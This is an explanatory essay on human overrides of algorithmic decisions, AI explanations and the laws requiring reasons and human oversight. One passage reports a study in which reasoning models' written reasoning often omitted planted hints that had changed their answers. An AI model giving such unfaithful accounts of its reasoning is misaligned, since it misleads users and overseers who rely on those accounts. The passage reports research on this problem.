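This comparison does not require guessing how long rejected applicants would have stayed. The researchers also found a partial substitute for those missing outcomes in applicants whom managers passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Among these late hires, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Because the firms eventually hired them,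 these late hires may have been better than the typical applicant whom a manager passed over.

The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. However, the pattern held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers who made more exceptions also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

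The study therefore gives good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, though some exceptions may have been wise. The managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Managers who hire for more complex jobs and then work with the new employees might do better.

### Bail judges and the few who beat the model

Judges face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based model scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and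 detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The law allowed these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, outcomes the researchers call misconduct. The researchers could therefore evaluate the judges and the model by the same standard.

A judge might override the model because she is more lenient than the people who set its cutoff, so her overrides alone don't show how well she predicts misconduct. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

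Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For example, three judges might release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and the misconduct rates among those they release might be 12%, 13% and 13.5%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone below that score gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers made such estimates for a range of risk scores, which gave them the model's likely results at each judge's release rate.

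In one study, judges' overrides of the model raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 10% of judges did better than the model, but about 90% did worse, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% later committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

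These estimates are uncertain, especially the 69%, which has a standard error of 14 points. They also depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the model, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved. The researchers also made a more cautious estimate, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst possibilities beyond that. This still put the share at 87% or more.

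The differences between judges don't seem to be luck. How well a judge did in the first half of their cases predicted how well they did in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. In principle, a court could use such records to decide which judges should have more freedom to override the model, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on.

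### Screeners who saw faulty scores

Overrides look much better when the model is malfunctioning. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk reports also carried a label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those reports uninvestigated.

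A software fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records contained something else. Many of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen.

The workers caught some of the faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports labeled high-risk, but only 57% of those labeled high-risk by mistake. Except at the top of the scale, they were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

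Nobody knows what happened to every child whose case the county didn't investigate, so De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recalculated score as their main benchmark. It was available for every report with a displayed score, but it is only the model's estimate with better inputs, so a worker who agrees with it isn't necessarily right.

The researchers therefore also looked at what social workers decided after visiting the families. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports. This is better evidence that the hotline workers had noticed real risk, though it covers only the reports they chose to investigate.

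The workers could override a faulty score without realising it was faulty, because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. The fault made the model less accurate but didn't affect what they knew. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to read the records without it. The study gives a good reason to let people override a model in case its software breaks, but it doesn't show that the workers could have outperformed a model that was working properly.

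*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes immigration officers whose tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers were only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

### Are people and AI better together?

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the problem of missing outcomes, because researchers can choose questions whose answers they know. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one average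 is 2.3 points below the other.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which of the two that was.

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with that performer (g) |
|---|---|
| People | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

In one group of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either alone.

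Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible reason is how often the person is right when the two disagree. If the person's and the model's errors were independent, the person would be right in about 61% of disagreements about birds but only 31% of those about reviews. Someone who trusted herself equally often on both tasks would therefore do much more harm with the reviews, even if she chose those moments equally well.

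People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, so the results may reflect that arrangement more than what people and AI can achieve together. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), when researchers instead use a statistical formula to combine judgements that people and AI have made separately, the combination often beats both.

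Berger and colleagues also reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and argued that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically did 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions that gave this feedback. With it, the person and model together scored slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

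The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that experts need feedback to develop reliable intuition. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so those who received it may have done better for other reasons.

Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers call this finding exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers,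 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could change.

### Doctors with language models

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors diagnose written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

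The doctors who had access to GPT-4 gained little from a system that outperformed them. But written cases favour a language model, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. The researchers also prepared the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

A field study from Kenya had a more encouraging result. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes, but they made the final decisions. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the model.

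In this study, the clinician formed a view first, and the model alerted the clinician only when it detected a problem. That may work better than asking doctors to consult a chatbot whenever they think they need help. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and patients in the two groups did not report clearly different recoveries. The study also compared clinicians with and without the model, so it can't show who was right when a clinician rejected an alert.

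### What good overriders do differently

The bail study gives the most detail about what separates judges who override a model well from those who do it badly. The better judges overrode the model about as often as the worse ones, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on the facts that the model used. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

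The better judges seem to have differed from the worse ones mainly in how they used information that the model lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, while the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings noted by court staff, which predicted more.

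The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, but this had no detectable effect on misconduct. The earlier case was almost irrelevant to the next defendant's risk, but it probably made the danger feel more real. These patterns are correlations among 62 judges, so teaching the worse judges to consider the same facts as the better ones might not make them equally good.

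Greater public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

Feedback is more promising, but a lender would have to collect it deliberately, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants its officer refuses would have repaid. It could make small loans to a random sample of the people she wanted to refuse, then compare their repayments with the model's predictions. It could also ask her to record her reason for each override, to learn which reasons tend to be good.

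People did not have to judge a strange rule in any of these field studies. The bail model used ordinary facts such as age and past arrests, while the hiring managers saw only a colour. The studies show how well people can improve on a model's decisions about individuals, which may be a different skill from judging whether an odd pattern is real.

A credit officer who overrides the pear scorecard because pears seem irrelevant has no information about the applicant that the model lacks. Her objection applies equally to everyone the model scores, so it is a good reason to test the scorecard on new borrowers but doesn't help her choose which decisions to reverse. Doctors who distrusted the asthma rule had a much stronger case, because they knew that asthma patients received intensive care, which the model did not include.

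## Do explanations help people judge a surprising decision?

A credit officer can object to a scorecard counting pears only if someone tells her that it does. In many experiments, researchers have tested whether people judge a model's outputs better with that kind of explanation. Most used ordinary features such as income or school grades, so a decision surprised participants only when they had expected a different answer. A few tested explanations that looked strange in themselves.

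### What counts as helping

An explanation helps people judge a model if it leads them to reject more of the model's wrong outputs without an equal increase in rejections of its right ones. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 80 of 100 loan applicants. Without explanations, a loan officer rejects 8 of the 20 wrong predictions and 16 of the 80 right ones. Explanations would help her if she rejected more than 8 of the wrong predictions and still only 16 of the right ones.

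| | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Right predictions rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 8 | 16 | 72 |
| **She judges better** | 12 | 16 | 76 |
| **She becomes more suspicious** | 12 | 24 | 68 |
| **She becomes more deferential** | 4 | 8 | 76 |

The officer reaches 76 correct decisions whether she judges better or defers more. But if she defers more, she improves only because the model is more accurate than she is, and she lets through 16 of its 20 mistakes instead of 12. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers can't tell which change occurred.

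*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that went beyond accuracy and measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Most asked people to decide before seeing the AI's answer, so researchers could count how often people who started out wrong switched to a right answer from the AI, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Asking participants how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for these counts, because people may trust it for agreeing with them.

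### Feature scores and similar cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only two features, while others saw only its predictions. Seeing the simple formula helped people work out what the model would predict, but not when to follow it. People who could see how the model worked were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in.

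In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants to think aloud to see how people reach such decisions. Half used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then went through them again with a model's predictions, ten of which were right and six wrong. They also saw feature scores from LIME for half of the cases and, for the other half, the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

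Participants used intuition to override the model in three ways. Some had a strong feeling about the answer itself. One, who knew a little about trucking, was sure that drivers earned more than the model predicted, so ignored its prediction. Others objected to the model's reasons, for example because they thought age should count for more than education. Some looked for signs that a particular prediction was unreliable, such as the model's mistake on a very similar person.

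With feature scores, participants did about as well as they had alone (60.6% versus 61.1% on income, and 64.4% versus 60.0% on professions). With similar cases, they reached about 71% on both tasks, better than both their accuracy alone and the model's 62.5%. The difference is clearest in decisions where only the participant or only the model had been right at the start.

| | Feature scores | Similar cases |
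|---|---|---|
| **Income: accepted the model's right answer** | 71% | 67% |
| **Income: kept their own right answer** | 43% | 50% |
| **Profession: accepted the model's right answer** | 72% | 58% |
| **Profession: kept their own right answer** | 41% | 75% |

Seeing similar cases helped people resist the model when it was wrong, but made them somewhat less willing to accept its help when it was right. Each percentage comes from only 14 to 24 decisions, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable.

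Feature scores seem to have interfered with people's own judgement. One participant scanned the coloured words in the biographies instead of reading the text, and another complained that the highlighting made them think less. Participants often couldn't tell whether a weight was too large or too small, so they deferred to the model. In four cases, people disagreed with the highlighting, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still followed the model's wrong prediction.

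The similar cases also gave participants a sign that a prediction might be wrong, which they seldom found in the feature scores. Chen and colleagues report 23 decisions in which the model's prediction was wrong and the model had also been wrong about both similar people. Participants answered correctly in 20 of them. When the prediction was wrong but the model had been right about both similar people, they answered correctly in only 9 of 33. The model was never wrong about both similar people when its prediction was right, so this sign gave no false alarms.

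The similar cases therefore seem to have helped partly because they supplied evidence. A feature score leaves the reader to rely on her own knowledge, whereas two similar people with known incomes let her test the model, on a very small scale, on cases close to the one she is judging. Participants still needed intuition to decide whether the people were alike. Copying the true answer for the nearest person would have given them the right answer only 60–63% of the time.

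The evidence for this advantage is limited. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning, nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and the researchers treat the figures as exploratory. Raees and Papangelis list feature scores and similar cases among the methods that had no effect on whether people relied on AI at the right times. Studies also differ in which similar cases they show, and people would learn much less from cases shown without their true outcomes.

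### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can explain a prediction in ordinary prose, which many people find easier to follow than a chart of scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve people's decisions. They asked GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a class, or whether a person earned more than a set amount, and to explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Then 320 participants made 20 decisions each. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations in one of the three styles.

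Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Persuasive explanations led to a smaller and less certain increase, and extreme ones may have put some readers off.

Explanations led participants to follow a fairly accurate model more often, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong. When participants saw only a prediction, they were fairly good at noticing which ones to doubt, and the explanations appeared to weaken that ability. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so someone needs to repeat it.

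Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, explanations had looked most promising when people received this kind of feedback. The feedback didn't make explanations useful here, though 26 cases, including practice, may be too few for anyone to learn when to believe a model's written explanations.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to find the missing panel in grids of shapes. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time when they saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation, either in prose or as a heat map, left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8%. Seeing the answer alone had barely changed the students'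 confidence, but adding the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

### Explanations that clash with expectation

The explanations in these experiments were seldom very strange. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for stranger ones. They trained simple models to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews and picked out words that predicted the rating well but seemed to suggest the opposite rating or neither. The word "problems" predicts a good review because satisfied buyers write that they had no problems. "Fit" predicts a bad one because people mention it mainly when a product didn't fit. Leaving out any of the chosen words made a model significantly less accurate, so the patterns were real.

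This study comes close to testing Selbst and Barocas's argument, because the researchers had confirmed the strange patterns before asking anyone to judge them. Of the 300 participants, 50 judged the words without help. They correctly identified which kind of review a word predicted in 50% of their answers, the same as guessing. They both identified the kind of review correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of their answers.

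On average, then, intuition didn't help people judge these words. Some words may still have misled nearly everyone, while most people got others right. The researchers also chose words that were unintuitive, so the result doesn't show how people would do on a typical pattern. And since every pattern was real, we can't tell whether participants would have been more doubtful about false ones.

Other participants could consult the reviews. A pie chart showing how often a word appeared in good and bad reviews led more people to the right answer, but they didn't find the chart alone especially helpful or trustworthy. Sample reviews and common phrases helped them see why the word mattered, and combining these with the chart worked best. A reader who sees "without any problems" a few times will stop finding the pattern strange. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, such patterns are unintuitive but not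 nonintuitive, since a good explanation makes sense of them. Sample applications from pear buyers wouldn't make sense of the pear scorecard in the same way.

People often invent a reason when nobody gives them one. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendrik Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews as if those words had determined the prediction. Participants came up with incorrect explanations of why the words mattered.

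In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found something similar when they gave data scientists standard explanation tools and a dataset with planted faults. For one fault, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as an analyst might when filling in missing values. The tools then showed that being 38 had a striking effect on income. One participant didn't know why it would, but accepted the result because the chart showed it clearly. The chart accurately reflected the model and contained the clue to the fault, but it didn't prompt the participant to question the data.

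People may also feel that they understand a model until someone tests them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran two studies, with 40 and 107 people, in which they showed participants without technical training SHAP scores for a model that predicted loan defaults. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it, much as people did after trying to explain how a zip works. Someone who has seen how a bad credit record affected a few applicants' scores may assume it affects everyone's the same way.

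Counterfactual explanations can mislead people about the world as well as the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned that an AI had predicted he earned less than £30,000. Others also read, for each of nine features, what would have changed the prediction. One explanation was that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

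People who read these explanations were more willing to recommend changes such as buying a plant. They rated the features as no more predictive of salary than people who had seen only the AI's prediction, so they seem to have mistaken predictors for causes. The effect was fairly small, and it didn't appear for education or type of employer, which people already thought affected salary. It appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people, but it was smaller when people saw a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes.

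The mistake is understandable because the same kind of sentence is sometimes good advice. Dana would get her loan if she raised her income to £37,500. But Tom wants the salary itself, and a plant would change only the prediction.

### Less scrutiny when the model agrees

People who already agree with a model have little reason to study its explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature scores shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

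Participants spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. In one case the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, and 87% of those who were shown the instruction didn't follow it. The researchers had assumed people would read the explanations. Because of this result, they abandoned their original analysis and studied what participants were doing instead.

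When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could somewhat tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they kept about half of their mistakes and gave up about a third of their right answers. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it.

Text explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched to the AI's suggestion in 77% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 73% of those where it was wrong, so the text gave them very little help in judging the suggestion.

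Skimming an explanation isn't necessarily a sign of confirmation bias. If a person and a model are both fairly accurate, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, so it can make sense to move on. To show bias, researchers would have to find that people judge the same explanation more favourably when it supports their first choice, which Spillner and colleagues didn't test. But their results do point to a practical problem, because people are least likely to read an explanation when they agree with the model, even though it might reveal a mistake that both have made.

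### A convincing explanation can still be false

People can use intuition to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model made its decision. A loan officer may know from experience that low income makes borrowers less likely to repay, but she can't tell from this whether the model used income at all.

Marusich and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give its prediction first and explain it afterwards. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the prediction. It might still have described the real reasons, but only a test on the model could establish that. GPT-4o gave the same prediction in all three styles for 111 of the 116 cases it received, so a reader who believed the neutral version and rejected the extreme one would usually have been reacting to different arguments for the same prediction.

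Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so those steps could affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether the steps mention what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably changed its choice, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

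Both models are old, and planted hints are an unusual kind of influence, so these percentages may not apply to newer systems or everyday questions. The researchers could find the omissions because they had planted the hints themselves. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen relevant steps leading to an answer, with no sign that anything was missing.

Even an unfaithful explanation can help someone judge an answer if explanations for wrong answers look worse, as in the highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a reader finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Then:

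probability that a convincingly explained answer is right = (0.70 × 0.90) / [(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.85)] = 71%

She has learned almost nothing from reading the explanation. If only 30% of the explanations for wrong answers had convinced her, the probability would have risen to 88%. With a model that writes fluently whether or not it is right, she is closer to learning almost nothing. Strange patterns make explanations even less useful to her, because a faithful explanation of a sound prediction may fail to convince her.

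### Answers that are cheap to check

An unfaithful explanation can still help if it gives people a quick way to check the answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI told participants which exit to take, sometimes wrongly, and the explanation showed the route. In a hard maze, checking whether a route hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route, and people who saw the AI's route accepted fewer wrong answers. Seeing the route made no clear difference in easy mazes, because people could solve those with little effort.

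On this account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. Many experiments with feature scores found no benefit because the scores gave participants nothing they could easily check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps people outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For most tasks, they argue, explanations don't make that possible.

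Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment fits this account well. They gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of its ten answers were right. Students who also read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%) than students who saw only the answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answers-only group and 60% for the AI.

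This is what an explanation should do, and a language model's written explanations did it. An LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage and may see where the argument fails. But each group had only 20 students, and those with explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The puzzles with missing panels also contained everything the students needed, yet explanations didn't help with them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal description back into shapes takes considerable effort, which would have made the explanations hard to check. They can't be sure, because the puzzle and logic experiments also used different AI systems and different explanations.

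A reader can easily check a decision when the evidence that settles the question is in front of her and the explanation can direct her to it. The explanation might point to the clause in a contract that answers a legal question, the line where a calculation goes wrong, or the place on an X-ray where a bone is broken. The reader needs enough skill to recognise the evidence, so the X-ray would help a radiologist more than a patient. She also has to look at it, and Spillner and colleagues remark that, in their own experience, people often notice that an AI has cited a source without reading it.

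Most predictions about people don't allow this kind of check. Readers can't confirm from an application form whether someone will repay a loan, or from a patient's notes what would have happened if the hospital had sent her home. An explanation can show what the model took into account, but readers can then judge it only by whether it sounds sensible.

Past cases with known outcomes can partly fill this gap, as they did for the participants who judged incomes. A lender could show its officer how earlier pear buyers had repaid, but she could learn very little from a handful of them. To have an 80% chance of telling a 7% default rate from the usual 5%, the lender would need records of about 2,200 pear buyers and 2,200 other borrowers.

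## Does the law require a machine's reasons to make sense?

Even if a lender collects those records and finds that pear buyers repay more often, it still needs to know whether the law lets it consider pear purchases. For decisions like this, lawmakers have separately required that lenders state their reasons, that a person take part, and that the reasons make sense. A lender can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A letter telling an applicant that she bought too few pears states a reason, though not a sensible one, and a credit officer could sign it without considering that reason.

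### Stating the reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses someone credit to tell the applicant the specific main reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official sample form lists 24 reasons, such as "length of employment", and a lender that uses it properly has some legal protection.

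The notice must give the factors that the lender's system actually used. But as Selbst and Barocas point out, the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a notice may cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

A notice like that can be accurate and still baffle the person who receives it. On the scorecard from around 1980, someone who had lived at her address for two years got 27 points, while someone who had just moved got 39. Suppose the lender refuses the two-year resident because she is five points short, and gives length of residence as the reason. She could gain 12 points immediately by moving, but would have to stay another five and a half years to gain as many at her current address. She will probably conclude from the notice that she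 should stay.

Even a simple scorecard can make it hard to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. Winnie Taylor, who described the old scorecard, also imagined one that adds up points for eight features. An applicant who is one point short could have passed by doing better on any of them, so all eight are main reasons. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B, thought applicants were unlikely to benefit from more than four reasons, but a lender that lists only four of the eight has to choose them arbitrarily.

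Congress also hoped that lenders would discriminate less if they had to reveal their reasons. Selbst and Barocas think this works only against the most blatant cases. A lender can truthfully cite a feature that happens to track race, and an applicant who sees only her own notice can't tell how the lender treated anyone else. But they suggest the notices have probably kept lenders away from very complex models. A lender may also decide not to count pears if it would have to cite them in a letter to a customer.

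The duty to give reasons still stood in late 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now responsible for Regulation B, amended the regulation in April, but the three areas it changed do not include notices of refusal (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

European law gives applicants more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant explaining the person's own case or only describing the system in general. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to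 know how the system had used their personal data to reach its result.

The court thought it might be enough to tell customers how much different data would have changed the result, much like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's right against the company's.

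If a lender used the pear scorecard to refuse an applicant, this ruling might require the lender to tell her that pears, photographs and shoes had lowered her score, and how many more pears would have changed the outcome. The court saw such explanations as a way to help people contest decisions. She could use hers to show that the lender had miscounted her pears. But to argue that pears shouldn't count at all, she would need evidence about pears and repayment, which the explanation doesn't contain.

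The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 also covers cases where a person made the final decision with the system's help.

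The main rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the article depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

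### Letting a person decide

Lawmakers can also require a person to supervise the machine, whatever its reasons are. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. This duty also now starts in December 2027 for lending and hiring systems.

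Article 14 doesn't require a person to make every decision. It requires overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't mention the tendency to reject a sound output because it looks odd.

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, a state law known as SB 1120 has barred software from denying, delaying or changing a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of whoever is treating her. The law thus requires human judgement where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so software may sometimes approve care that a patient doesn't need.

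Both laws rest on the assumption that people will catch enough of a machine's mistakes to justify their involvement. The field studies of overrides give this mixed support. Most of the bail judges did worse than the model, but the child-welfare workers caught some faulty scores. The assumption is more likely to hold when the person has information the machine lacks. A doctor, for example, can phone a colleague and learn that the patient has already tried the cheaper drug. Neither law requires organisations to measure how often human overrides are right.

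### Using only sensible reasons

American regulators have come closest to requiring reasons that make sense, mainly because of a doctrine called disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial minority, can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. A lender or employer can defend the practice by showing that the business needs it, unless an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

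In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how a feature in a credit score could pass this test. The OCC would not investigate further if the feature was statistically related to repayment and had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness (quoted in Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2016, *Incomprehensible Discrimination*). Pears might have met the first condition but not the second. That would not have made using them illegal, but it would have invited further scrutiny.

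Carol Evans of the Federal Reserve similarly advised lenders in 2017 that each feature should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Selbst and Barocas interpret this as a precaution against lawsuits. If a model counts pears, a plaintiff can argue that they are a poor substitute for something more sensible that the lender should have measured directly, such as income. A lender that uses only features with an obvious link to repayment avoids that argument.

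In 2011 two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, also issued guidance to banks on "model risk", the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model. They recommended that banks run statistical tests on a model's results and also use experts' judgement "to check the intuition behind the outcomes".

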